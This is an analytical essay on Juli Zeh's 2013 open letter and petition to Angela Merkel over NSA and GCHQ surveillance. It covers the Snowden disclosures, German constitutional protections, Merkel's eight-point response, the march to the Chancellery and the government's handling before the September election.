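# Juli Zeh's 2013 open letter to Angela Merkel on NSA surveillance

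## What Germans had learned about surveillance by July 2013

On 25 July 2013, the German novelist and lawyer Juli Zeh and other writers published an open letter asking Chancellor Angela Merkel how her government meant to respond to the mass surveillance of people in Germany. Seven weeks earlier, newspapers had begun to print documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications. The letter became a petition, and on 18 September, four days before a federal election, about twenty writers carried 67,407 signatures to the Chancellery in Berlin.

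Zeh could assume that her readers knew much of the background. They had followed the disclosures almost daily, most had a rough idea of how the German constitution applies to telephone calls, and six days before the letter they had heard Merkel explain herself to the press.

### The disclosures

Friedhelm Greis recounts the disclosures in a chronology for iRights.Media's *Jahresrückblick Netzpolitik 2013* (2013), a yearbook on internet policy. The story broke on 6 June, when the Guardian and the Washington Post reported that a programme called PRISM, running since 2007, gave the NSA direct access to user data at companies such as Microsoft, Yahoo, Google and Facebook. The data included search queries, e-mail contents, transferred files and live chats. Microsoft and Facebook denied knowing of the programme, and James Clapper, the head of US intelligence, backed the companies' account on 8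 June. It therefore remained unclear whether "direct access" was accurate. Nobody disputed that PRISM existed, and President Obama defended it as a way to fight terrorism and pointed to the court that supervises it.

Unlike PRISM, which draws on data from the companies, Tempora draws on data from cables. The Guardian revealed on 21 June that GCHQ, the British signals intelligence service and the NSA's closest partner, was using Tempora to tap global internet traffic, analyse large amounts of personal data and exchange them with the NSA. In *Frontalangriff auf die Freiheit*, published in the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung on 9 July, Justice Minister Sabine Leutheusser-Schnarrenberger (2013) wrote that one of the tapped lines was reportedly a transatlantic fibre-optic cable in northern Germany. She had asked the British and US governments for an explanation. The British government replied that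 everything was done according to law and that secrecy prevented it from saying more, while the US government had not replied.

The figure that stuck in Germany came from the magazine Der Spiegel, which reported on 30 June that the NSA monitored some 500 million e-mails, text messages or chats in Germany each month. On 3 July the government and the security agencies said that they had known nothing of any US surveillance of German internet traffic. Only in early August, as Greis records, the Bundesnachrichtendienst (BND), Germany's foreign intelligence service, confirmed that it had itself been passing millions of connection records to the NSA. It said that the records came from its surveillance abroad, under a 2002 agreement, and that it removed data on German citizens before handing them over. If that is right, the 500 million figure reflected the BND's close cooperation with the NSA rather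 than American spying on Germans. That would also be uncomfortable for the government, because the Chancellery supervised the BND.

According to a further report on 20 July, the BND and the Verfassungsschutz, the domestic intelligence service, were using XKeyscore, NSA software for searching intercepted internet data. Both agencies answered that they were only testing it and that they did not pass data to the NSA by the million. The Guardian published the fullest description of the software on 31 July, after Zeh's letter, in documents according to which analysts could access nearly everything a typical user does online.

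Nobody outside the intelligence services could say how many people in Germany the NSA and GCHQ were watching. Leutheusser-Schnarrenberger admitted that the depth and breadth of PRISM and Tempora were unclear, and objected that the public could not weigh the intrusion against the benefit without knowing how far the intrusion went.

### The law at stake

Article 10 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, protects the privacy of letters, post and telecommunications. The state may restrict this right only under a statute. The main such statute for the intelligence services is the G10 Act, named after the article, which sets the conditions under which they may intercept communications.

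German law also protects informational self-determination, the right to decide how one's personal data are disclosed and used. The Federal Constitutional Court recognised this right in 1983, in a case about a national census. The judges held that people who cannot tell what others know about them may stop doing things they are entitled to do, such as attending a meeting, and that this harms democracy as well as the individual. On this view, surveillance does harm even if no one misuses the data.

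Germans were therefore arguing about suspicionless surveillance, the collection of people's data without any concrete suspicion against them. They had already fought over a domestic version, a statute that required telecommunications companies to store everyone's connection data. The Constitutional Court struck down the statute in 2010 but did not rule out such storage altogether. Leutheusser-Schnarrenberger recalled in July 2013 that the court had treated the storage as an especially serious intrusion, of a breadth previously unknown in German law. The statute had covered only who contacted whom and when, while PRISM, according to the newspapers, also covered what people wrote.

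The Basic Law binds German public authorities, not the NSA. Kai Biermann writes in the iRights.Media yearbook that neither the BND nor the NSA breaks its own country's law by monitoring residents of the other country, because that law expressly allows a foreign intelligence service to do so. The same e-mail is therefore strongly protected against one service and hardly at all against another. In a text published by Datenschutz Bremen, the journalist Heribert Prantl described a parallel world, beneath the floor of the Basic Law, that holds basic rights in contempt.

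There are still two ways to hold a German government answerable. One is to show that its own services took part, which is why the XKeyscore report mattered. The other is to invoke the duty to protect, the doctrine that the state must shield people's basic rights against others as well as refrain from violating them itself. *Zum „Grundrecht auf Sicherheit"* (2008), a paper by the Bundestag's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste), traces this duty to the right to life and physical integrity in Article 2 and to the sentence in Article 1 that obliges all state authority to respect and protect human dignity. It also notes that lawyers disagree about how far such claims to protection go. Basic rights are primarily a defence against the state, and a duty to act leaves a government far more discretion than a prohibition does. A court can therefore order a ministry to stop reading letters much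 more easily than it can tell a chancellor what to say to the US government.

### Merkel's press conference of 19 July

Merkel held her annual summer press conference on Friday, 19 July. She began with that summer's floods, the euro and the budget, and then turned to the NSA (Bundespressekonferenz, 2013).

The central question was whether there was blanket collection of data from people in Germany in breach of German law. Merkel said that she had learned of the matter from press reports, that the inquiries were still going on, and that anyone who had come to hear their results had come with the wrong expectation. She declined to analyse PRISM. When a journalist reminded her that she was a physicist, she answered that studying its details was not her job and that she had since changed her profession.

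What she offered was a principle. On German soil, everyone must obey German law. The end does not justify the means, and not everything technically feasible is permissible. "Germany is not a surveillance state," she said, but a country of freedom, and it was this sentence that Zeh's letter would take up six days later. Then came a programme in eight points:

1. The Foreign Office would negotiate an end to the 1968 agreements with the United States, Britain and France that had given the former Western Allies special rights in connection with the G10 Act.
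2. Experts would go on talking to the Americans about possible data collection in Germany, and a new "NSA surveillance" unit in the Verfassungsschutz would report to the parliamentary oversight panel.
3. Germany would seek an additional protocol to Article 17 of the UN's International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, with modern data protection rules that also cover intelligence services.
4. In the planned EU data protection regulation, Germany would press for a duty on companies to disclose when they pass data to countries outside the EU.
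5. The foreign intelligence services of EU member states would draw up common standards.
6. The economics minister would work with the European Commission on an ambitious European IT strategy.
7. A national round table would look for better conditions for firms that make security technology.
8. The association Deutschland sicher im Netz ("Germany safe on the net") would expand its advice to citizens and companies.

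These points are a weak answer to the NSA. The last three concern industry and self-help. The fourth does not cover the intelligence services because, as Merkel explained under questioning, the EU has no competence over them. The third and fifth needed the agreement of governments that had good reasons to refuse. The first was the easiest to deliver, and on 2 August the government announced the end of a 1968 agreement. But by Merkel's account, officials had always said that the Allies no longer used their rights under it. If that was true, ending the agreement changed the law but had no practical effect.

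The larger problem with Merkel's rule is that it applied only "on German soil". When asked what citizens could do to protect themselves, she correctly pointed out that much of their data leaves Germany, that German data protection law stops applying when it does, and that she could not simply demand that other countries adopt German law. The United States could therefore have followed her rule exactly while PRISM went on collecting Germans' messages from servers in America.

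Merkel said Obama had agreed to a review, but the Americans had not yet made even the limited promise to respect German law in Germany. She said she would rather wait than receive a promise that later proved untrue. The Americans had also not answered a detailed list of German questions. Merkel said the sooner the answers came, the better, but she did not commit to a date or say whether they would come before the election on 22 September.

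Merkel was more definite about the conduct of Germany's own services. The day before the XKeyscore report appeared, she said that they worked on a clear legal basis, that their cooperation with friendly services was a matter of course, and that she had no reason to doubt them. Another journalist asked whether she had lately had the uneasy feeling, when on the telephone at work, that big brother in America was listening. She answered "No." Three months later, news broke that the NSA had apparently tapped her mobile phone.

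### Friedrich's "super fundamental right"

Three days before the press conference, Interior Minister Hans-Peter Friedrich reported to the Bundestag's oversight panel on his trip to Washington. According to DW's *NSA* (2013), he said that NSA intelligence had prevented dozens of attacks, some of them in Germany, and defended surveillance as a protection against terrorism. The opposition learned little from his report. Friedrich had also urged Germans to take more care with their data online. Steffen Bockhahn of the Left party replied that intelligence services would not give up because users were careful, and that suggesting otherwise treated people as fools.

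That week Friedrich also called security a *Supergrundrecht*, a "super fundamental right" that outweighs the others. The legal scholar Cara Röhner (2015) records in *Sicherheit als rechtswissenschaftliche Praxis* that he was mocked for this. Maximilian Steinbeis (2013) wrote on his constitutional law blog, in *Nachtrag zu Minister Friedrichs "Supergrundrecht" auf Sicherheit*, that security was not a fundamental right at all, let alone a super one. In *Sicherheit über alles?*, Martin Schmetz (2013) rewrote the opening of the Basic Law to fit Friedrich's view, making human security inviolable instead of human dignity.

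According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste, the constitutional lawyer Josef Isensee had already proposed a basic right to security in a 1982 lecture, and Otto Schily, interior minister at the time of the attacks of 11 September 2001, used the idea to justify tougher laws. Schily conceded that the Basic Law did not directly contain such a right but thought it did so indirectly, arguing that a person threatened by terror and crime does not live in freedom.

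Friedrich's argument has some basis. Röhner quotes a judgment in which the Constitutional Court counts the security of the state and its population among the indispensable constitutional values. But the judgment gives security the same rank as other such values, and Friedrich's argument required a higher one.

Ordinary basic rights belong to individuals and limit the state. The deeper objection is that a right to security would give the state a reason to cross those limits against any individual in the name of everyone. Critics cited by the research service say this turns liberty rights into their opposite. They add that the Basic Law already protects the individual's life, health and freedom, and that security is a task of the state, not a right. Leutheusser-Schnarrenberger, who sat in the same cabinet as Friedrich, had made the argument a week before he spoke. She was attacking Schily,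 to whom she attributed the word *Supergrundrecht*, and said that if security always came first, the liberties in the Basic Law would become meaningless.

### Zeh, Trojanow and "Angriff auf die Freiheit"

Zeh, who holds a doctorate in law, had been writing about surveillance for years. Her novel *Corpus Delicti* (2009, published in English as *The Method*) imagines a free society that turns into a surveillance state. In the same year, she and the novelist Ilija Trojanow published *Angriff auf die Freiheit* ("Attack on Freedom"), a polemic against security laws.

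The book does not deny that terrorism is dangerous, but at its launch, which DW covered in *The threat of security* (2009), Trojanow said that the only real danger lay in society's reaction to it. He and Zeh compared terrorism with risks that Germans tolerate without suspending civil liberties. DW cited the book's figures of some 5,000 road deaths a year, 15,000 deaths from flu, and about 9,000 from heat in the summer of 2003. In a separate essay, *Security versus freedom*, Trojanow criticizes the common view that the two ideals need balancing, which is how Merkel would frame the matter in 2013. The comparison of death tolls has an obvious weakness, since defenders of the intelligence services can reply that terrorism kills few people because surveillance prevents attacks. Friedrich made this kind of argument when he claimed that dozens of attacks had been foiled, but the evidence was secret.

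## What the letter of 25 July 2013 said and who signed it

The open letter is a little over 400 words long in Gregory Barrett's English translation, which CounterPunch published in autumn 2013. Richter's doctoral thesis on Zeh (2016) quotes the letter's main sentences in German, and at two points they are noticeably sharper than the translation. Zeh started the initiative, and most accounts treat her as the author, though Richter refers to "co-authors".

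### The complaint

The writers begin with PRISM. They tell Merkel that people in Germany have learned from the press that foreign intelligence services record their phone calls and electronic messages without concrete suspicion. The services can identify people's friends from metadata, the record of who contacted whom and when, and can also see their political views, movements and even moods. The writers say the "transparent man", an old catchword of German privacy campaigners, has become real.

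The writers say that people cannot defend themselves against this surveillance, complain about it or see their files. They add that the intelligence services keep their own methods as opaque as they can while private life becomes transparent. The writers' gravest charge is that Germany is experiencing "an historic attack upon our democratic rule of law", which turns the presumption of innocence into general suspicion against millions.

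The point about defencelessness holds up well, including for German surveillance. Deiseroth, a judge at the Federal Administrative Court, points out in *NSA-Ausspähungen und der demokratische Verfassungsstaat* (2014) that under the G10 Act people cannot go to court over an interception until the authorities have told them about it, and they cannot know whether or when that will happen. Deiseroth adds that the parliamentary oversight bodies meet in secret and do not give the people affected the procedural rights they would have in court.

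The writers then respond to Merkel's press conference. She had said that Germany was not a surveillance state, and they reply that "unfortunately, it is". They also quote her as saying that she preferred to wait, and answer that they do not want to. Quoting only that part is a little unfair, because Merkel had said that she would rather wait than receive an American promise that later proved untrue, which is a defensible position.

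The letter then accuses the German government itself. In Barrett's version, the impression is growing that the government has "tacitly accepted" what the American and British services do. The German phrase, *billigend in Kauf genommen*, is the standard legal formula for one kind of criminal intent, in which someone foresees a harm and accepts it without wishing for it. Zeh is a lawyer and presumably knew this meaning. Sigmar Gabriel, the chairman of the Social Democrats, had raised a similar suspicion in the same newspaper, asking whether Merkel knew of the NSA's practices. The government sharply rejected the suggestion, as the Duitsland Instituut reported.

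### Four questions

The writers ask whether it is politically wanted for the NSA to monitor German citizens in ways that the Basic Law and the Federal Constitutional Court forbid German authorities to use. Barrett translates *politisch gewollt* as "politically desirable", but the writers are asking what the government intends. Their premise also needs a qualification, because the G10 Act allows the BND to screen international communications without suspecting anyone in particular. The political monthly Blätter called this practice, known as strategic surveillance, "the German Prism". German authorities may therefore carry out some suspicionless surveillance within statutory limits, but they may not collect everything.

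In the letter, Zeh asks whether the German services profit from American information and whether that is why Merkel hesitates. Friedrich had more or less answered the first question nine days earlier, when he credited the NSA with preventing attacks in Germany. The second concerns Merkel's motives, and no chancellor would have answered yes.

In the letter's most concrete question, the writers ask how the BND and the Verfassungsschutz can justify using XKeyscore to monitor search engines without a legal basis. They assume that both agencies were using the software and that the law didn't allow it, but both points were in dispute. The BND had been using it since 2007, while the Verfassungsschutz said it had only a test version. Whether either agency needed a new legal basis depends on what data it fed into the software, because searching lawfully intercepted data is different from intercepting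 more. Outsiders did not know enough to judge this in July 2013. Still, this was the question the government was best placed to answer, since it concerned German agencies acting under German law.

Finally, the writers ask whether the government is bypassing the rule of law instead of defending it. They suspect that when a German service is barred from collecting certain data, it gets them from a partner that is allowed to. Deiseroth writes that data also went the other way. American agencies could ask the BND or the Verfassungsschutz to intercept communications under the G10 Act, and the German service then had to hand over all the material, not only its findings. Because such exchanges can undermine a legal protection without anyone breaking the law, Merkel's assurance that the German services worked on a clear legal basis did not answer the question.

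### Two demands and no programme

At the end, the writers demand that Merkel tell the country the full truth about the spying and explain what the government intends to do about it. Their last sentence is "Madame Chancellor, what is your strategy?"

In a television comment translated by Global Voices (2013), Zeh explained why she wanted both. She compared the affair to burglars emptying a house while the residents and the property managers look on. The managers call out that they demand a full explanation, and the burglars shout back that this is fine, get into their car and drive away. On this view, an inquiry is of little use if nobody tries to stop the burglary.

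How Merkel should stop it, the writers do not say. They name no statute to pass or repeal, no treaty to sign and no agreement to cancel. Other campaigners were far more specific:

- Digitale Gesellschaft (2013), a digital rights group, published an open letter with Greenpeace Germany, the Chaos Computer Club and others on the same day as Zeh's. They wanted the authorities to notify every person affected after each act of digital surveillance, and to disclose every agreement that weakens informational self-determination.
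- The Green politicians Göring-Eckardt and Trittin (2013), in *Schutz für Edward Snowden*, had asked Merkel on 2 July to protect Snowden, arguing that he had served Germany's interests. Zeh and her co-signatories mention Snowden only as the source of the disclosures.
- The civil liberties group freiheitsfoo (2013) told the German parties in November to cancel the agreements under which Europe passed bank transfer and airline passenger data to the United States, along with the Safe Harbour rules for companies, and to stop the transatlantic trade talks.

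Later descriptions sometimes make the July letter more specific than it was. In its biography of Zeh, the International Literature Festival Berlin says the writers demanded a ban on illegal data collection by the NSA, but they did not. In December 2013, Zeh and others did call for a specific binding instrument, an international bill of digital rights that the United Nations would adopt, as Cote (2013) reported in *Authors protest spying*.

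Because the letter was vague, people who disagreed about asylum for Snowden or about the trade talks could sign the same text. But the vagueness also left Merkel able to reply that the eight points she had announced six days earlier were her strategy. The letter does not mention those points. It is odd that the writers did not argue that they were inadequate, since that argument was not hard to make.

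### Does surveillance breach the presumption of innocence?

In law, the presumption of innocence is a rule of criminal procedure that obliges the state to prove guilt before it punishes. The European Convention on Human Rights grants it to everyone charged with a criminal offence, but the NSA had not charged people in Germany with anything. The presumption also doesn't rule out surveillance, since the police may tap the telephone of a murder suspect who is presumed innocent until a court convicts him. If tapping a telephone did breach the presumption, targeted surveillance would be worse than mass surveillance because it singles someone out as a likely criminal, and the writers plainly did not believe that.

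Their position is better described as a rule that the state should have a reason to do with a particular person before it intrudes on that person's privacy. Trojanow put this more exactly in the Neue Zürcher Zeitung on 2 August, in a passage that Deiseroth quotes. He wrote that the agencies now start from a suspicious society rather than a suspicious individual, and screen all of it to pick out the dangerous, the critical and the unruly.

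Read this way, the appeal to innocence adds to the 1983 census ruling, which explains the harm of surveillance largely by its effect on people who cannot tell what others know about them. A rule requiring the state to give reasons also protects people who never think about surveillance. And it answers the familiar claim that those who have nothing to hide have nothing to fear, because the state has to explain itself. Deiseroth responds to that claim by asking why the state wants to know about someone who has nothing to hide.

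Some of the letter's allies overstated Germany's legal limits on surveillance. In *America*, first published in the Guardian, Basil (2013) claimed that Article 10 permits no surveillance of an individual without court approval, and concluded that "only those who may be guilty should be watched". A German press comment carried by Watching America's *Attack on a Friend* likewise demanded concrete suspicion of a serious crime and a judge's decision in every case. Under German law, as Deiseroth explains, the interior ministry orders interceptions by the intelligence services, and a four-member commission elected by the Bundestag approves them. No judge has to be involved, and strategic surveillance does not require a suspect, so the BND did not meet the standard these writers applied to the NSA.

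Defenders of the programmes can also reply that storing everyone's data accuses nobody, and that analysts look only at the few records that a search turns up. To answer them, a critic has to ask whether the searches achieve enough to justify the storage. Deiseroth cites a New America Foundation study from January 2014, according to which bulk collection played a demonstrable part in at most 1.8 percent of 225 terrorism cases. This is a stronger argument against suspicionless surveillance than the presumption of innocence, but the study appeared after the letter.

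A better legal argument was available in July 2013. In the text published by Datenschutz Bremen, Prantl treats the NSA's dragnet as the worst case for the general right of personality, from which the Constitutional Court had derived the right to informational self-determination. Zeh could have based the same complaint on that right and the court's 2010 ruling on data retention, both settled law. She instead chose a phrase familiar from courtroom dramas, which was probably the right choice for a letter meant to collect signatures.

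### How far must a government protect people from an ally?

The writers remind Merkel that the constitution charges her with protecting citizens from harm. The wording recalls the oath that chancellors swear under the Basic Law, to avert harm from the German people. Nobody can sue a chancellor over the oath, but the duty to protect is a legal obligation. What it requires is much less clear when the threat comes from another state.

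Deiseroth infers from Article 1 of the Basic Law, which binds all state authority to the basic rights, that German bodies must use every means at their disposal to prevent unlawful interference with those rights. He lists some of these means. No state may exercise its authority on another's territory without permission, and international law leaves every state free to defend itself against spies. German criminal law already punishes the interception of data and work for a foreign intelligence service, and American statutes do not excuse acts committed in Germany. The Humanistische Union's *Offene Fragen zum Überwachungs-GAU* adds that the Verfassungsschutz had a statutory task to curb the spying on the population and took no steps to do so.

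The courts have been more lenient towards governments. In 1987 the Federal Constitutional Court rejected complaints about American chemical weapons stored in Germany. It held that a government breaches its duty to protect only if it does nothing, or if its measures are wholly unsuitable or inadequate. Deiseroth concedes that German courts give the executive extremely wide discretion on intelligence matters. By the 1987 standard, Merkel's eight points, weak as they were, would probably have been enough.

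Germany's options also depended on where the NSA collected the data. If it tapped a cable in Germany, the government could, in principle, investigate and prosecute. Deiseroth notes that under an agreement supplementing the NATO Status of Forces Agreement, German prosecutors need American consent to charge US forces personnel, or the civilians attached to them, for acts in the course of duty. If the data was collected in America, Germany could only negotiate. Negotiation requires some agreement about what the other side is doing wrong, and the historians Berg and Mausbach (2013), in *Wie der Prinz in seinem Schloss*, warned German readers that what counts as private is by no means settled and that Americans have long seen it differently.

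Merkel was the right addressee because the Chancellery supervised the BND and only the government could negotiate with Washington. Watching America's *Intelligence* (2013) takes the more cynical view that everyone spies on everyone, friends included, and that only elected legislatures can end the excesses, which implies that the writers should have addressed the Bundestag or the US Congress. The writers had a strong political claim, but they presented it as settled constitutional law, even though a court would not have forced Merkel to do more than she did.

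The signatories also framed their claim in terms of German citizens, although Article 10 protects foreigners in Germany as well. In ECCHR's *Es geht nicht um „wir gegen die“* (2015), a human rights lawyer made this objection to a later stage of the debate. He disliked its nationalist undertone and cared little whether German, French or American services carried out the surveillance.

### "Surveillance state"

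The Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung used the phrase "surveillance state" in its headline, so readers saw that the letter contradicted Merkel before they reached its questions. The phrase carries particular weight in Germany, which, as Words Without Borders put it, is still coping with the legacy of two dictatorships.

The term "surveillance state" had also meant something fairly definite. In a speech at the award of a whistleblower prize to Snowden that August, the television journalist Mikich (2013) recalled that the census, the bugging of homes, computerised dragnet searches and data retention had earlier brought tens of thousands of Germans onto the streets against a "surveillance state". In each case the German state was watching people in Germany, whereas the main accusation in 2013 concerned foreign states.

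Merkel and the writers were therefore addressing partly different subjects. She was describing how German authorities behave, while they were describing life in Germany when someone records one's messages. Both descriptions could be true. They conflict only to the extent that German services took part, and on 25 July the public evidence for that was little more than the XKeyscore report, since the BND had not yet confirmed its transfers to the NSA. The headline was stronger than this evidence justified. At the same prize ceremony, the historian Foschepoth (2013), in *Überwachungsstaat Bundesrepublik Deutschland*, put a question mark after the phrase and called Germany both a partner and a target of American intelligence. That description fits the facts of that summer better than Merkel's sentence or the newspaper's.

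### The signatories and the two publications

Barrett's translation lists 26 signatories, beginning with Zeh, Trojanow and the journalist Carolin Emcke. Many are novelists, including Eva Menasse, Ingo Schulze, Sten Nadolny, Saša Stanišić and Feridun Zaimoglu. The film directors Angelina Maccarone and Andres Veiel, the playwright Falk Richter and the education scholar Micha Brumlik also signed, so calling the group "writers" is slightly imprecise. Some signatories had a family history of state surveillance. Trojanow's parents, for example, had fled political persecution in communist Bulgaria.

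Other counts of the first signatories are 30, 48 and more than 60. The figure of 48 comes from news coverage in the first days, when the petition had just passed 5,000 signatures, and is the best number for the letter as printed in the newspaper. Words Without Borders, looking back, counts "more than sixty other prominent writers" besides Zeh, which probably includes people who joined later. The lists of 26 and 30 are most likely early or shortened.

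Richter writes that the letter appeared simultaneously in the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung and on the petition site Change.org on 25 July. Global Voices says the writers posted it to Change.org "later", but the difference can hardly be more than a day or two, because thousands of people had signed by 28 July. The "Offener Brief" to Merkel listed in Penguin Random House's table of contents for Zeh's collected essays is a different letter, from 2014, in which Zeh compares digitalisation to the Industrial Revolution.

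The newspaper brought the letter to politicians and the rest of the press, under names its readers knew. Change.org let anyone add a name. The authors did not need to change the text for it, because they had written as "we citizens" and never as writers.

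## The petition, the march to the Chancellery and the response

By 27 July, two days after the letter appeared, more than 5,000 people had signed it on Change.org, according to *'Surveillance society'* (2013) by the Russian state broadcaster RT. On 16 September Basil, a British novelist living in Berlin, put the total at 65,000 in the Guardian. Two days later the writers took boxes printed with the exact number, 67,407, to the Chancellery. CounterPunch (2013) rounded this to "67,000", and DW rounded it to "some 70,000" in October.

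In January 2014, the translator Isabel Fargo Cole gave a higher figure in Words Without Borders, writing that the petition had gathered nearly 80,000 signatures. The writers had delivered fewer than that on 18 September, although Cole's wording could suggest that they delivered them all then. Most likely the petition stayed open and people kept signing, especially after the news about Merkel's telephone broke in October.

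The petition's 67,407 signatures equal roughly one for every 900 of Germany's 62 million or so eligible voters, though not all the signatories were voters. Basil calls them German citizens, but anyone could sign, and Richter (2016), in *Echoes and Oscillations*, mentions many international writers among them. The petition ran on Change.org, which brought publicity but no public hearing. Petitions on the Bundestag's own site normally earned a hearing if they gathered 50,000 signatures within four weeks.

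The petition was one of several protests against surveillance. On the Saturday after the letter appeared, people demonstrated in cities across Germany. RT reported that Joachim Gauck, the federal president and a former East German dissident, had said that the fear of foreign services recording people's calls and mail limits their feeling of freedom. Gauck added that anyone who exposes such things out of conscience deserves respect. German presidents have little power, but Gauck was popular, and he described the same harm as the writers.

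### "Off the table"

The government gave its main response on 12 August, when the petition was about three weeks old. Ronald Pofalla, who ran the Chancellery and coordinated the intelligence services, told the Bundestag's oversight panel that the accusations against the Americans and the British were "off the table". DW's *US offers 'no-spy' agreement* (2013) gives his grounds. The NSA had declared in writing that it was prepared to observe German law in Germany, and the American and British services had assured the government that they carried out no comprehensive surveillance there. Washington had also offered talks on a "no-spy" agreement. Pofalla argued that it could never have made this offer if its assurances were untrue.

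That last argument is a bad one, because a country that spies on an ally can still offer to negotiate about it, and the offer is an easy way to calm the ally down. The talks later failed, and the Bundestag's inquiry report records that the American side disputed having offered such an agreement at all.

Pofalla had a better case on the 500 million communications a month, since the BND now said it had supplied those records itself. In his October statement, *Pressestatement von Kanzleramtsminister Ronald Pofalla nach der Sitzung des Parlamentarischen Kontrollgremiums* (2013), Pofalla said the summer's two core accusations concerned the alleged collection of German citizens' data by the million and the cooperation between the American and German services.

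However, Pofalla went beyond this evidence when he told the panel that nobody was violating the basic rights of millions of Germans. The American promise, like Merkel's rule, applied only within Germany, and the general British assurance did not explain what GCHQ was doing with its cables.

He was also asking the panel to trust the BND's account of its own transfers. According to Das Parlament, the Bundestag's weekly newspaper, Der Spiegel's report on those transfers in early August had contradicted what Pofalla told the panel earlier. Members of the opposition doubted that the German services could reliably filter out Germans' data before passing the rest on. The governing majority refused to commission an independent expert opinion on whether they could. The opposition complained about this refusal again in *Vorgehen der Bundesregierung gegen die US-Überwachung der Internet- und Telekommunikation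 in Deutschland*, a set of questions to the government from the following Bundestag term.

Even some members of the coalition were less sure than Pofalla. Hartfrid Wolff, who represented the junior partner, the Free Democrats, on the panel, said he was satisfied but would look closely at the British and American assurances (FDP-Fraktion, *Wolff*, 2013). The next day his party colleague Leutheusser-Schnarrenberger, still justice minister, said that the affair was not over and that Germany needed a new agreement with the United States.

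Although they were the largest opposition party, the Social Democrats mostly could not benefit from the surveillance affair, because their leader in parliament, Frank-Walter Steinmeier, had run the Chancellery when Germany agreed to closer cooperation between the BND and the NSA. The government made sure voters knew this. Steinmeier replied that the agreement had served to investigate the attacks of 11 September 2001 and offered to testify at once. The coalition refused, saying that the panel had not had time to prepare, which Steinmeier called "outrageous".

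On 6 September the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion (2013) made a sounder objection, that an agreement between governments not to spy on each other would do nothing about spying on citizens. In *Überwachung der Internet- und Telekommunikation durch Geheimdienste*, the Greens Ströbele, von Notz and colleagues (2013) put formal parliamentary questions to the government on 27 August about surveillance by American, British and German services. The government has to answer such questions in writing, while Zeh and her co-signatories had no comparable way to compel a reply.

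### The government's case

Two days after Pofalla's appearance, the government was due to report progress on Merkel's eight points. A draft dated 9 August, the Bundesregierung's *Maßnahmen für einen besseren Schutz der Privatsphäre* (2013), shows what it had done in three weeks:

- The Foreign Office had ended the old agreements on interception with the United States and Britain on 2 August and with France on 6 August. It was now asking the Americans and the French for permission to publish the texts.
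- Friedrich had sent Brussels a proposal on companies that hand data to authorities outside the EU. They would have to go through the formal procedures for legal assistance between states, or report the transfer to a data protection authority and get its approval first.
- The foreign minister, Guido Westerwelle, had presented the planned UN protocol on privacy to EU colleagues and would take it to the General Assembly in September.
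- The Verfassungsschutz had set up its unit on American, British and French surveillance, under the agency's vice-president.
- The BND had invited its EU partners to a first meeting on common standards.

Friedrich's proposal stands out because it went further than Merkel, who had spoken only of requiring companies to disclose such transfers. Requiring prior approval would have given European regulators a veto over some of them. Most of the other items are letters, invitations and meetings, but a government can hardly produce much else in three weeks.

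The draft also gives the government's reasons. According to the draft, the government had to protect people against attacks and crime as well as intrusions on their privacy, and the law had to balance the two. Other democracies struck that balance differently, partly for historical reasons. The draft also says the Americans had meanwhile explained that they did not record internet communications en masse and without cause, but collected those of suspects in areas such as terrorism, organised crime and weapons proliferation, and for the external security of the United States. They had also begun to declassify parts of their programmes. In a later answer to parliament, the Bundestag's *Aktivitäten der Bundesregierung zur Aufklärung der NSA-Ausspähmaßnahmen und zum Schutz der Grundrechte*, the government added that it wanted to establish the facts before drawing conclusions.

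Much of this is reasonable. Germany relied on American warnings about terrorism, and a chancellor who accuses an ally based on newspaper reports needs to be right. The government also conceded in the draft that citizens were asking "legitimate questions".

But wanting to establish the facts first is inconsistent with declaring the accusations settled, as Pofalla did. In the draft, the government says it is still pressing the Americans to answer the questions it sent them in June, so he closed the matter while his own government was waiting for the answers. The draft also does not mention XKeyscore, the subject of the letter's most concrete question.

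### Eighteenth of September

On the Wednesday four days before the election, just over twenty authors walked to the Chancellery carrying cardboard boxes. Richter reconstructs the scene from television footage. Some boxes had a red sign with white lettering that read, in effect, that 67,407 people were saying "No, you can't!" Others showed Merkel's mouth, crossed out in red, with the same slogan, a reversal of Barack Obama's "Yes we can" from the 2008 campaign. The writers had called the event a "march on the Chancellery" and alluded to the March on Washington of August 1963, which more than 200,000 people joined.

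The writers read the letter aloud. A high security fence kept them off the grounds, and at least one of them tried to lift a box over it, though the footage does not show whether the box got across. When a policeman gave the group orders, they laughed and obeyed without hurrying.

In *Wanted*, a report for DW, Bruck (2013) writes that the writers stacked boxes of signatures on paper in front of the building. Merkel, who was busy with her campaign, did not come out and sent an employee, "an anonymous worker", instead. According to Words Without Borders, she had declined to receive the group. When the writers announced the march, they had accused the government of "strategic trivialization", and this reception probably reinforced that view.

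Chancellors turn down many delegations, and Merkel had little to gain from meeting twenty articulate critics in front of cameras four days before an election. But the government could easily have answered in writing by sending Zeh the progress report it had ready, with a covering letter. No written answer has come to light. Zeh said on 10 December that the letter had gone unanswered, as Cote reported, and Richter still knew of no reply when writing in 2016.

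On 22 September Merkel's Christian Democrats and their Bavarian sister party won 41.5 percent of the vote, their best result since 1990. The Free Democrats, whose justice minister had been the cabinet's sharpest critic of the surveillance, fell just short of the five percent they needed and lost all their seats in the Bundestag. The Pirate Party, which had made online privacy its main cause, won 2.2 percent.

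Surveillance clearly did not decide the election, but voters may still have been unhappy with it. A voter who wanted to punish Merkel over the NSA had to find a party that would do better, and the only party large enough to replace her was led in parliament by a man who had supported the BND's agreement with the Americans.

### Was Merkel playing for time?

Two days before the march, Basil accused Merkel of delaying tactics and wrote that the chancellor was hoping to sit the issue out until after the election. In August, Der Spiegel had similarly described Merkel as working hard to dissipate the anger before the vote, in a report that Transcend (2013) reposted. Pofalla's hurry to close the matter fits this reading, although it does not prove what Merkel's motives were.

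Like Zeh, who had compared the government to property managers calling after burglars, Basil complained that it was making gestures instead of acting. Her example was a German police helicopter that flew low over the US consulate in Frankfurt to photograph the antennae on its roof. She pointed out that DE-CIX, one of the world's busiest internet exchanges, lies beneath the same city, and said she was sure the Americans were monitoring it, though she offered no evidence. She also dismissed as weak Merkel's argument that e-mails between Germans may pass through American servers, beyond the reach of German law, but Merkel was right about this, and it was the hardest part of the problem.

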